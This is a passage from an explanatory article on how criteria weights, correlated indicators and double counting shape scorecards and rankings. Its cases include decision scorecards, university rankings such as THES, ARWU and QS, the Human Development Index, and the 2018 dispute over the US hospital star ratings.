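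Flat B can win even if the couple don't weight all four lines equally. It wins whenever character carries more than 37.5 percent of the weight. Character started with 33 percent, and splitting it raises its weight to about 42 percent if the pull towards equal weights is 0.5, as in the earlier example.

Whoever designs a scorecard can therefore influence the result without changing a score or stating a weight. An estate agent selling Flat B could supply a checklist with several lines on character and only one on cost. The imbalance can also be unintentional, since experts naturally divide their own subject most finely. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that people with a stake in a decision know their own field in detail and also want to include objectives that favour the option they prefer.

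### Weighting the headings first

An obvious remedy is to set the weights from the top down. The couple first divide 100 percent between cost, closeness and character, then divide character's share between the neighbourhood and the building. If character gets a third, its parts split that third however many there are, and Flat A still wins.

This depends on people weighting the headings sensibly, and a heading with more parts may deserve more weight. In an example from Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, one heading has two parts, another has five, and all seven parts are equally important. The larger heading should therefore get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people give each heading half the weight, each part gets 25 percent under the smaller heading but only 10 percent under the larger. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. Splitting a heading can therefore leave each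 part too light under top-down weighting, although it makes the heading too heavy when people weight all the parts together.

They looked for this in 61 published environmental and energy cases, most of which weighted the headings and their parts separately. In 23 cases where the headings had unequal numbers of parts, they had 103 sets of weights from individuals or groups. In 71 percent of these sets, the average part under the heading with the fewest parts got more weight than the average part under the heading with the most. The asymmetry bias would produce this pattern, but the weights could also be right, because analysts may divide a heading into many parts that are each minor. Nobody knows what weights the participants would have given without bias.

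The same cases give little support to a general preference for equal weights, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list as a bias that is hard to correct. In the sets where this could be tested, the lowest-weighted heading averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, though a preference for equal weights could still have narrowed that gap.

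Some analysts hide the parts until people have weighted the headings, so that the amount of detail can't influence the weights. But then people may not know what they are weighting. Morton and Fasolo (2008), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe a weight in a sum as an exchange rate that converts an improvement on one scale into an improvement on another. The right weight for cost therefore depends on whether the options differ by a hundred euros or a hundred million. In one wind-farm case that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert cite, a participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in cost.

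A better method, called swing weighting, is to describe the worst and best option on each criterion and ask people how much the move from one to the other is worth. This is easier to answer for a specific part than for a broad heading, which is why Marttunen, Belton and Lienert prefer to start with the specific parts. Showing people the detail may distort the weights, but hiding it may leave them weighting a label. A reasonable compromise is to collect weights both ways and ask people to explain any large difference.

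Headings can also change judgements when nobody states a weight. A balanced scorecard groups a business's performance measures under four headings: finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. *A Note on the Judgmental Effects of the Balanced Scorecard's Information Organization* (Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio, 2002) compared participants' evaluations of managers from the same measures with and without this grouping. The grouping made evaluations more moderate when several unusually good or bad results fell under one heading, but made no difference when those results were spread across the four headings. One plausible reason is that people treat results under the same heading as partly repeating the same information, which would reduce double counting if the results overlap but lose information if they don't.

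In an earlier experiment, Lipe and Salterio's *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), participants evaluated two divisions using scorecards with some measures in common and others unique to each division. Only the common measures affected their evaluations. Adding a measure to a form doesn't always change the evaluation, especially if people have nothing to compare that measure with.

### When correlated criteria belong in the same sum

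Decision analysts require a set of criteria to have certain properties before they add up the scores. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list six, of which three matter most for double counting. Completeness means that the criteria cover every important consequence of the options. Non-redundancy means that no consequence appears under two criteria. Preferential independence means that the amount of one criterion a person would give up to gain some of another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. For a weighted sum, an improvement on one criterion must also be worth the same whatever the scores on the others.

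None of these requires the scores to be uncorrelated. Suppose a town is deciding what to do about its old sewers. It values preventing each case of groundwater contamination at €1 million and each street flood at €0.5 million.

| Option | Contamination cases prevented | Floods prevented | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit without floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
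| Patch the worst pipes | 1 | 2 | €0.5m | €1.5m | €0.5m |
| Replace the pipes | 3 | 6 | €4m | €2m | −€1m |

Contamination and floods correlate perfectly, because better pipes prevent both. But preventing floods is worth the same to the town whether or not the groundwater is clean, so the two benefits are preferentially independent and the town should add their values. If an analyst drops floods as a duplicate criterion, the town patches its pipes when it should replace them.

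The example shows that correlation doesn't always need correcting. Correlation depends on which options are being compared, whereas the weights describe what the town values. The analyst could drop floods and double the weight on contamination, which would give the right answer for these three options. But if an engineer then proposed storage tanks that prevent six floods and no contamination, the shortened list of criteria would give them no credit. Adding the tanks would also lower the correlation, so a method that sets weights from correlations would change the weights even though the town's values had stayed the same. Contamination and floods together have a large influence on the ranking, as they should, because pipes that prevent both are worth more.

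This reply applies only when each score measures a separate consequence. It doesn't cover scores that share a marker's error, as some in the writing tests may, or criteria that indicate the same quality, like clarity and readability on the essay form.

Even uncorrelated criteria can be unsuitable for a simple sum. A parking space is worth less to someone who lives next to a railway station. Across a city's flats, parking and closeness to a station might be unrelated, but a form that gives full credit for both overstates the value of a flat that has both. PSI's *Interacting criteria*, a page from a Swiss research institute, describes two responses. The analyst can merge the criteria, for example into "ease of getting around", or use a formula that allows for interactions, such as the Choquet integral, which can give a combination of criteria more or less weight than the sum of their separate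 weights. Using such a formula requires people to answer more questions, and harder ones.

### Separating means from ends

Redundancy often arises when a list of criteria includes both a goal and a way of reaching it. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues mention the amount of phosphorus entering a lake and the overgrowth of algae and plants that it feeds. If residents care about phosphorus only because it feeds this overgrowth, lowering phosphorus has no extra value to them once the overgrowth score is fixed, so scoring both counts the same benefit twice.

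Analysts look for such pairs by drawing a network with an arrow from each means to the ends it serves. Among the 19 criteria in a Swiss plan for a wastewater system, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues found three that could count as means: the quality of management, the capacity of the drains and the number of drain failures. For example, an overflowing drain can spread infection, and the plan had separate criteria for infections.

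Deleting all three could be a mistake, because a collapsed drain can also block traffic and damage property, which the infection criteria don't cover. The analyst could replace "drain failures" with a criterion for disruption and damage, which would cover these effects without counting infections again. Sometimes a means has to stay because nobody can measure the end, but then people have to guess how the two are related. In an experiment that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert describe, people gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness it caused.

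The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, draws a similar distinction between ultimate objectives, such as economic growth, and immediate ones that a project's outputs can directly affect. It tells officials to concentrate on criteria that contribute to the immediate objectives and, through them, to the ultimate ones. An appraisal that gave a new road points for shorter journeys and again for the growth they bring would count part of the same benefit twice.

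### Pruning a long list

Even when no two criteria overlap, a long list can easily give minor criteria more combined weight than participants intended. In three of the 61 environmental and energy cases, the five to eight least important criteria together had as much weight as the most important one, though participants may have wanted that.

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues compared several ways of shortening a list of criteria, using data from the Swiss wastewater plan and a Finnish study of where peat extraction might harm water quality. They drew networks of means and ends, and also tried what they call relevancy analysis, which considers how important a criterion is in general and how much the options differ on it. Protecting groundwater is important, but the Swiss options all scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on one groundwater measure and all scored the same on another. Criteria like these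 can be dropped because they hardly affect the choice.

They also calculated correlations. Of 153 pairs of criteria in the Swiss case, 15 had correlations stronger than 0.8, some of them negative. This was partly because the planners had built the options from packages of measures, and some packages did well on many criteria at once. The researchers found it hard to decide which criteria to remove using statistics alone, because they couldn't tell from a positive correlation whether two criteria overlapped or only shared a cause. Strong negative correlations helped them see where options that did well on one criterion did badly on another, and so where the weights needed most care.

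Finally, the researchers tested how changing a weight or removing a criterion affected the ranking. When they removed six criteria from the Swiss list, the best option changed for only one of the ten people whose weights they had, and that person's top two options swapped places. This suggests the shorter list would have been good enough for that choice. It doesn't show that the six criteria were redundant, since a new option might differ on exactly those.

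The work was retrospective, and only one person in each case answered the relevancy questions, so it can't show whether a group with conflicting interests would agree on what to cut. People may object when their criterion disappears, even if the ranking stays the same. Merging criteria avoids some of these objections but can reverse the splitting bias: people may give the merged criterion less weight than they gave its parts combined. An analyst who merges air and water into "environment" can check for this by asking for the new weight and comparing it with the old total.

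## University rankings: stated weights and actual influence

University rankings publish their weights as percentages, and most readers take them to show how much each criterion matters. In 2008 the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES) gave 20 percent of its world ranking to the staff-to-student ratio and 10 percent to employers' opinions. In *Ratings and rankings* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measured each criterion's influence and found that employers' opinions had more than twice as much as the staff-to-student ratio.

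### The correlation ratio

Their measure is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905:

Sᵢ = Var(E[composite | xᵢ]) ÷ Var(composite)

Here E[composite | xᵢ] is the average composite score among universities with a given score on indicator i. One could estimate it for the staff ratio by grouping universities with similar ratios and averaging the composite scores in each group. S is close to 1 if these averages vary almost as much as the individual composite scores, and 0 if every group has the same average. Equivalently, S is the fraction by which the variance in composite scores falls, on average, when one compares only universities with the same score on that indicator.

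When the composite rises in a straight line with the indicator, S is simply the square of their correlation. In the three-criterion example, where clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, the total has a variance of 4.8 and a covariance of 1.9 with clarity and 1 with accuracy, so:

S for clarity = 1.9² ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.75

S for accuracy = 1² ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.21

Readability also gets 0.75. The three values add up to about 1.7 instead of 1, because the variance that clarity and readability share counts in full for each of them. By this measure, clarity has 3.6 times the influence of accuracy, compared with 1.9 times when influence is measured as a share of the variance.

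Paruolo and colleagues prefer S to variance shares because a share can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a portion, and because S also captures curved relationships. But if indicators are uncorrelated and have equal variance, one with twice the weight of another has four times the S. So unless the stated weights are equal, S won't match them even in a ranking with no overlap between indicators.

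### Two rankings from 2008

The next table gives results for 400 universities in the THES ranking. The fourth column rescales the S values to add up to 100 percent, as Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo do in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a short version of the same work. The last column shows what those percentages would be if the indicators were uncorrelated and equally spread out.

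| THES indicator | Stated weight | S | Share of influence | Share expected without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 | 36% | 63% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 | 17% | 16% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% | 16% |
| Employers' opinions | 10% | 0.54 | 24% | 4% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% | 1% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% | 1% |

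In both comparisons, employers' opinions had much more influence than their weight of one tenth suggests, almost certainly because they correlate with more heavily weighted indicators. The most likely of these is academics' opinions, since both surveys ask people which universities they think are good and so probably reflect general reputation. The staff ratio, which was the ranking's main measure of teaching, had less than half the influence its weight suggested. Academics' opinions seem to have had close to their stated 40 percent of the influence, but this is partly luck, because squaring the weights raises their share and the influence that other indicators gain through correlation lowers it again.

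The Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses no opinion surveys. Its six indicators overlap much more than those of THES, with an average correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.24.

| ARWU indicator | Stated weight | S | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 0.88 | 19% |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 | 19% |
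| Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 20% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Articles in two large citation indexes | 20% | 0.70 | 15% |
| Performance relative to size | 10% | 0.76 | 17% |
| Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 0.65 | 14% |

In this ranking, an indicator with a weight of 10 percent has about as much influence as one with a weight of 20 percent. Some of the overlap between indicators comes from how they are defined. The size-adjusted indicator is a weighted average of the other five divided by the number of academic staff, so every achievement it counts has already earned points under those five. The citation indexes also include *Nature* and *Science*, so a single paper in *Nature* raises a university's score on three indicators.

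Paruolo and colleagues summarised each ranking by the largest gap between an indicator's relative weight and its relative influence, both measured against the indicator with the largest weight. In THES, employers' opinions had a quarter of the weight of academics' opinions but two-thirds of the influence, a gap of 0.42. The largest gap in ARWU was 0.36, so they concluded that ARWU was more consistent with its stated weights. The difference is small, and the order can reverse depending on how smooth a curve the analyst fits to the data. The statistic also reveals little about overlap, since ARWU got the better result even though its indicators overlap far more.

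### The Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) shows how little stated weights can matter to a ranking. The index compares countries on health, education and income. Paruolo and colleagues analysed the 2009 version for the 142 countries with complete data:

| HDI indicator, 2009 | Stated weight | S | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
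| Income (GDP per person) | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of income but almost the same influence. Every pair of indicators correlated at 0.70 or more, so each indicator alone would rank the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". That is a fair description of the overall ranking, but the weights still matter to a government that wants to raise its country's score, because a given improvement on the life expectancy scale adds three times as much to the total as the same improvement on the enrolment scale.

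In 2010, the UN replaced the index's literacy and enrolment indicators with one education score, based on mean and expected years of schooling. It also gave health, education and income equal weight, and multiplied the three scores together instead of adding them. After these changes, the S values were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, so influence matched the stated weights almost perfectly. Adding the scores would have given a similar balance, so multiplication did not cause the match. Equal weights, with similar spreads and correlations, are enough to produce a close match even when all three criteria measure the same thing, so a match is no evidence that an index is free of double counting.

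### Working backwards from influence to weights

If the stated weights don't produce the intended influence, a designer might look for weights that do. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem. They solve it for straight-line relationships, and when all indicators have the same variance the solution is:

w = c × R⁻¹g

R is the matrix of correlations between the indicators, R⁻¹ is its inverse, g is the list of square roots of the intended influences, and c is a number that makes the weights add up to 1. There is exactly one answer as long as no indicator is an exact combination of the others.

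Suppose the teacher wants clarity, readability and accuracy to have equal influence. If clarity and readability each have weight w, their covariance with the total is w + 0.9w, or 1.9w. Accuracy's covariance with the total equals its own weight, so that weight must be 1.9w. The weights are then about 26, 26 and 49 percent. This is nearly the same as merging clarity and readability into a single criterion with half the total weight, which is a sensible way to treat near-duplicates.

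Other intended influences require absurd weights. Suppose a form has only clarity and readability on it, and a teacher wants readability to have half the influence of clarity. Even with a weight of zero, readability has an S of 0.81, because the total is then just the clarity score and readability predicts it well. Reducing readability's influence to half that of clarity requires a weight of 2.13 for clarity and −1.13 for readability, so an essay would lose marks for being easy to read.

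The 2009 HDI has the same difficulty. Its stated weights imply that enrolment should have a third of the influence of income, but no set of non-negative weights can achieve that. When every pair of indicators correlates at 0.70 or more and no weight is negative, the least influential indicator must have at least 0.70², or 49 percent, of the influence of the most influential. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would give each indicator its stated influence in five indexes, including both university rankings, and four of the indexes needed negative weights.

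*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a computer search that can handle curved relationships. One of its cases was the Resource Governance Index, which rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining.

| Component | Stated weight | Share of influence | Weight needed for influence to match |
|---|---|---|---|
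| Reporting practices | 0.20 × 2 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Restricted to positive weights, the search gave nearly all the weight to reporting practices and almost none to the other three components. Even then, reporting practices had 37 percent of the influence instead of the target of 40. The new weights moved South Africa down 31 places and Algeria up 18.

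The search worked much better for an index of how well land retains water. Its five indicators were only weakly correlated. Although they had equal weights, the slope of the land had about three times the influence of groundwater storage. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 made all five equally influential. Reweighting can correct for differences in spread fairly easily, but it works less well when indicators are strongly correlated and the designer wants them to have very different influence.

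### Weights as exchange rates

Some of the disagreement over correcting weights arises because "weight" can mean either an indicator's importance or its exchange rate with other indicators. Experts who divide 100 points among indicators usually think they are stating importance, but Saltelli and colleagues point out that in a weighted sum they are setting exchange rates. Changing the weights to get the intended influence also changes those rates.

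In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) argue that each criterion's influence should match its stated weight. They propose essentially the same formula as Paruolo and colleagues, but without ruling out negative weights, and find it hard to imagine a good reason for letting correlations in the data interfere with weights that people chose on principle. Reading the weights as exchange rates provides such a reason, since the correlation between floods and contamination did not make preventing a flood worth any less to the town with old sewers.

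The Resource Governance Index has a similar problem. Becker and colleagues suggest that it could drop the three components that ended up with almost no weight, because reporting practices are correlated with them and already capture much of the same information. That may be true of the countries as they are now, but if the components were dropped, a country that reformed its mining laws without changing its reporting would get no credit, and the index would no longer give governments a reason to make such reforms.

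*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) criticises a related measure of influence, Shapley effects, for giving credit to a variable that isn't in the formula just because it correlates with one that is. The correlation ratio does this too, as the readability criterion with zero weight shows. It is a reasonable measure of how well an indicator predicts the ranking, but a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed the indicator or a university improved on it.

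One way to make weights reflect importance is to compare universities in pairs instead of adding up their scores. Saltelli and colleagues describe a method of this kind that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. In each pair, the university that does better on an indicator gets that indicator's whole weight, however small the difference. This removes the effect of unequal spreads but not double counting. In the example of the two essays, Essay Y would get two-thirds of the weight by being better on both clarity and readability.

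### Official advice on correlated indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre wrote the standard manual on such indexes, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It notes that designers have often responded to double counting by choosing indicators with low correlations or giving correlated ones less weight. The handbook recommends a rule-of-thumb threshold above which a correlation counts as a symptom of double counting, but it doesn't propose a number.

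The handbook also warns against relying on correlation alone and advises considering what each indicator means. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the percentage of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the percentage that had a website. The handbook asks whether the two indicators deserve less weight or measure different aspects of adopting technology, and leaves the question open. There is a decent case for keeping both, since a firm can use the internet for years without building a website. But a firm usually needs the internet to have a website, so a firm without internet access tends to lower its country's score on both indicators, and the index's designer has to decide whether it should count twice.

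The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives more definite thresholds. It advises designers to consider whether the weights should account for correlations, and then check how each indicator correlates with the composite. It treats an indicator as dominant if that correlation is above 0.95, under-represented if it is between −0.3 and 0.3, and in conflict with the other indicators if it is below −0.3.

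These checks are easy but would miss a lot. In the straight-line estimates for the 2008 THES ranking, the indicators' correlations with the total ran from about 0.32 for international staff to 0.88 for academics' opinions. Every indicator would pass, including the staff ratio and employers' opinions, whose influence differed most from what their weights suggested. A designer worried about double counting also needs to compare the indicators with each other.

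There is also a practical case for leaving correlated criteria alone. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) concludes that if indicators are mostly positively correlated and the rankings are stable, the simplest transparent way of combining them is good enough. In its example, 13 of 16 alternative methods gave results that correlated with a simple average at 0.88 or more. The example uses only ten made-up countries, so it can't show how large the differences would be in real data. A ranking can also be stable because it counts one quality many times, in which case no method of combining the scores will remove the double counting.

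### Different universities, different weights

Another objection to correcting weights, which also came up in the discussion of the town's sewers, is that the corrected weights change whenever the set of universities or countries does. *Optimising Composite Indicators with Sensitivity Analysis* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that an indicator's importance depends on the sample.

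Choosing weights that give the criteria equal influence can reverse the ranking of two unchanged essays, because those weights depend on how the rest of the class writes. Essay X, which is more accurate, beats Essay Y, which is more readable, whenever accuracy has more than 43 percent of the weight. In a class where clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, equal influence requires a weight of 49 percent for accuracy, so X wins. In a class where they correlate at 0.4, it requires 41 percent, so Y wins.

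Defenders of influence measures can reply that keeping the stated weights fixed doesn't avoid the problem, because each indicator's influence then changes with the sample. A designer can hold either the weights or the influence constant, but generally not both. Dependence on the sample is not a fault when describing one year's ranking, since a ranking only compares the universities in it.

The reply is a weaker defence of using corrected weights to produce the scores. Becker and colleagues partly accept this. In their 2017 article they advise against applying the weights blindly and recommend using them to learn how far an index is from what its developers intended. They also describe a compromise in the Global Innovation Index, whose developers have used only weights of 0.5 or 1 since 2012, chosen so that indicators have similar influence within their group. Such coarse weights are less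 likely to change when correlations shift slightly, and readers can understand them. A designer could also calculate weights from a reference year and keep them for several years, but this would let the indicators' influence drift in the meantime.

### The rankings now

The Shanghai ranking still has its 2008 weights, according to *UniRank* (2026), a paper on estimating university rankings. The THES ranking, a joint project with the company QS, which supplied the data, has split in two. According to *Unpacking the metrics* (Badiuzzaman, 2025), QS kept the original framework when the partnership ended, while Times Higher Education developed a new one.

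In its current guide, QS (2026) gives academics' opinions 30 percent of the weight, citations 20 percent, employers' opinions 15 percent and graduates' employment outcomes 5 percent. The staff-to-student ratio gets 10 percent, half its 2008 weight. Duke and da Silva Siqueira (2026), in *QS World University Rankings 2027*, report that the method is the same as the year before and last had a major revision for the 2024 edition.

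The two opinion surveys together have 45 percent of the weight, down from 50 in 2008. Ross (2026), in *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*, an article for QS's magazine, calls them "strongly correlated" but gives no figure. This correlation probably gives reputation more influence than its stated weight suggests. The sustainability indicator, which has 5 percent of the weight, also includes opinion scores of its own, but these add about 0.6 percent to reputation's share of the total, which is too little to matter much.

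Ross argues that the surveys measure different things, and some universities do score very differently on them. The London School of Economics, for example, gets 99.7 from employers and 81.3 from academics. Such cases are a good reason not to merge the two surveys, but they don't show that the surveys should have a combined weight of 45 percent, since for most universities one score largely repeats the other.

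Badiuzzaman correlated each indicator with the overall score for Australian universities in the 2025 edition. Academics' opinions, employers' opinions and employment outcomes correlated strongly with the score, although employment outcomes have a weight of only 5 percent. The staff ratio and sustainability correlated weakly or negatively. This resembles the pattern from 2008, but Australian universities are a small part of the more than 1,500 ranked, and their staff ratios may vary in unusual ways.

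Even the full list is a selected sample, because QS assesses over 8,000 universities but ranks only universities in the top 20 percent for academic reputation. This narrows the spread of reputation scores, which tends to lower the indicator's measured influence among the universities that remain. An analysis of the ranked universities could therefore find that reputation had a modest influence on their order, even though QS had already used it to select them.

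## US hospital star ratings: weights taken from correlations

Correlations between indicators change how much each one influences a university ranking, even when the ranking states its weights. In the US hospital star ratings, correlations also determined many of the weights themselves from 2016 to 2020. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, gives most US hospitals between one and five stars. In 2018 the formula shifted most of the weight for patient safety from one measure to another, and some hospitals learned they were about to lose two stars.

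### From 57 measures to five stars

YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale research centre that developed the ratings for CMS, describes the method in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019). The calculation started with measures, 57 by the end of 2017, such as the death rate after pneumonia and patients' opinions of how well nurses communicated. CMS standardised them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and sorted them into seven groups. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience each had 22 percent of the weight, while effectiveness, timeliness and the use of medical imaging each had 4 percent.

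People chose those group weights, but nobody chose the weights within a group. CMS used a latent variable model, which assumes that each hospital has a single hidden level of quality in each group and that every measure partly reflects it:

score on a measure = average + loading × hidden quality + error

When the data are standardised, a measure's loading is its correlation with the hidden quality. Under the model, the correlation between two measures equals the product of their loadings, so a computer can search for the loadings whose products best match the correlations in the national data. Measures that correlate more strongly with others in their group get higher loadings. Results based on more patients have more influence on the search.

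CMS then used the loadings to estimate each hospital's hidden quality. Apart from an adjustment for patient numbers, a measure's weight in that estimate is roughly proportional to:

loading ÷ (1 − loading²)

A measure with a loading of 0.9 gets a relative weight of 4.7, and one with a loading of 0.2 gets 0.21. The first weighs about 23 times as much as the second, although its loading is only 4.5 times as large.

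Finally, CMS averaged the group scores using the fixed weights and left out hospitals that reported too little data. A clustering program sorted the rest into five categories, placing each hospital in the category whose average score was closest to its own.

### Why overlap attracts weight

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to get weights from correlations. It looks for the weighted sum with the largest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In the three-criterion example, where clarity and readability correlate at 0.9 and accuracy is uncorrelated with both, the first principal component gives clarity and readability weights of 0.71 each and accuracy a weight of zero. This sum has a variance of 1.9, and moving any weight to accuracy would lower it. Equal weights left accuracy with 21 percent of the variance, but these weights leave it with none. Essay Y now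 beats Essay X however accurate X is. (Whitening does the reverse and lowers the weight of correlated criteria.)

A latent variable model gives the same result here. The loadings for clarity and readability must multiply to 0.9, and the product of each with accuracy's loading must be zero, so accuracy's loading is zero. The loadings for clarity and readability could be about 0.95 each, or 1 and 0.9, since both pairs fit the correlations equally well. With only two correlated criteria, the data don't determine how they should share the weight.

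The two methods differ because principal components summarise all the variation in the scores, while a latent variable model is meant to separate what the measures share from the error in each. In an example from *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance* (Adelman, 2020), measure A correlates at 0.5 with both B and C. If B and C are uncorrelated with each other, the first principal component gives A a weight of 0.71 and B and C 0.5 each, while the latent variable model gives A all the weight.

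This happens because A's squared loading has to equal the product of its correlations with B and C (0.5 × 0.5) divided by the correlation between B and C. When B and C correlate at 0.25, A's loading is 1. When they correlate below 0.25, A's loading would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the model sets it to 1, which makes A a perfect measure of the hidden quality. B and C then add no information. If B and C correlate at 0.5, all three measures get equal weights.

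CMS's version also adjusted for patient numbers and could score hospitals with missing measures. CMS ran a separate model for each group of measures, so overlapping measures could take weight only from others in their own group. If accuracy were the only measure in its group, it would keep all the weight the designers gave that group.

Adelman also shows how the weights can jump. Suppose measures A and B correlate at 0.51, C and D correlate at 0.49, and no other pairs are correlated. Because the model allows for only one hidden quality, it puts all the weight on the more strongly correlated pair. If the next year's correlations are 0.49 and 0.51, all the weight moves to C and D. Principal components would do the same. A hospital that scored 1 on A and B and 0 on C and D could improve to 1.1 on A and B and 0.2 on C and D, and still get a lower overall score after the weights move.

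### The dispute of 2018

The safety group had eight measures. Six were infection rates, one was the complication rate after hip and knee replacements, and one, PSI-90, was itself a composite of ten indicators, including falls and sepsis after surgery. According to YNHHSC/CORE, PSI-90's loading had always been above 0.90 and no other measure's had been above 0.20.

Those loadings imply that PSI-90 correlated with the other measures at no more than about 0.2. Its loading was high because the hidden quality the model estimated was almost identical to PSI-90. In the essay example, two near-duplicates leave little weight for a third criterion, whereas in the safety group a single measure left little weight for seven others that were only weakly related to it.

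CMS let hospitals preview their July 2018 ratings in May. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. Adelman explains that most of the safety weight had moved from PSI-90 to hip and knee complications, which affect far fewer patients. Rush calculated that a single measure determined about 98 percent of a hospital's safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. The shift more likely came with the July 2018 ratings than the December 2017 ones, because Adelman's calculations for December still have nearly all the weight on PSI-90. Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush University Medical Center* dates it to December.

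Other hospitals noticed too. In HFMA's *Hospital Concerns Push CMS Time Out on Star Ratings* (2018), Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association said that some hospitals were losing two or more stars even though their data hadn't changed. The weights had changed so much that she wondered whether someone had entered the data the wrong way round.

On 12 June, CMS postponed the release. It said it needed time to analyse how changes to some measures had affected the ratings and "to address stakeholder concerns". PSI-90 had new data, a new coding system and new weights for its ten indicators. YNHHSC/CORE later confirmed that such updates could substantially change the loadings, and that safety scores from December 2017 and July 2018 correlated much less than in earlier periods. It also counted the large changes in stars:

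| Period | Hospitals | Lost two or more stars | Gained two or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to July 2017 | 3,556 | 20 | 10 |
| July to December 2017 | 3,600 | 17 | 52 |
| December 2017 to July 2018 | 3,630 | 73 | 79 |

About 4 percent of hospitals moved by two or more stars in the last period, compared with 2 percent and 1 percent in the earlier ones. YNHHSC/CORE may have recalculated these figures with a later version of the method. If so, the previews could have contained more large shifts.

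CMS released new ratings in February 2019 after two technical changes. It would drop any measure with a significantly negative loading, since a hospital could in theory lose points for doing well on that measure. It also began weighting infection rates by the volume of care, such as patient days, instead of by the number of infections it had predicted. PSI-90 was again dominant, with a loading of 0.90. Rush got four stars, according to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*. Since Rush didn't return to five, the shift in weight probably doesn't explain its whole fall.

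YNHHSC/CORE's loadings for July 2018 were 0.88 for PSI-90 and 0.20 for hip and knee complications, the reverse of the pattern hospitals had complained about. These figures appear to include the new weights for the infection measures. If so, a change in how CMS counted patients for those six minor measures was enough to return most of the weight to PSI-90.

### Correlations were only part of the cause

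Adelman attributes the instability to fitting a single hidden quality to measures that reflect several. In most groups of measures, the first principal component explained only 20 to 40 percent of the variance, whereas analysts usually look for at least 70 percent. Researchers at HSS, an orthopaedic hospital in New York, also found that slight changes to the data could shift the safety model's emphasis from one measure to another.

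But the adjustment for patient numbers mattered at least as much. YNHHSC/CORE calculated the February 2019 loadings with four different adjustments for how precise each result was:

| Safety measure | Patient numbers (CMS's method) | Logarithm of patient numbers | Confidence intervals | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
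| Central-line infections | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Catheter infections | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Infections after colon surgery | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Infections after hysterectomy | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MRSA infections | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With no adjustment, PSI-90 drops from the highest loading to joint second-lowest. YNHHSC/CORE didn't know exactly why adjusting by patient numbers had such a large effect, but it suspected that the counts were too skewed and too dissimilar, since some were of days and others of admissions. Adjusting by confidence intervals fitted the data best and gave fairly even loadings. Weights derived from data still depend on choices such as how to adjust the loadings, which few readers of the ratings would have known about.

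Removing PSI-90 didn't solve the problem either. YNHHSC/CORE tried replacing it with its ten component indicators and splitting the safety group into medical and surgical safety. The loading for hip and knee complications then went from 0.42 to 0.98 and back to 0.43 over three successive ratings. CMS's expert panel generally opposed the split.

### The case for the model

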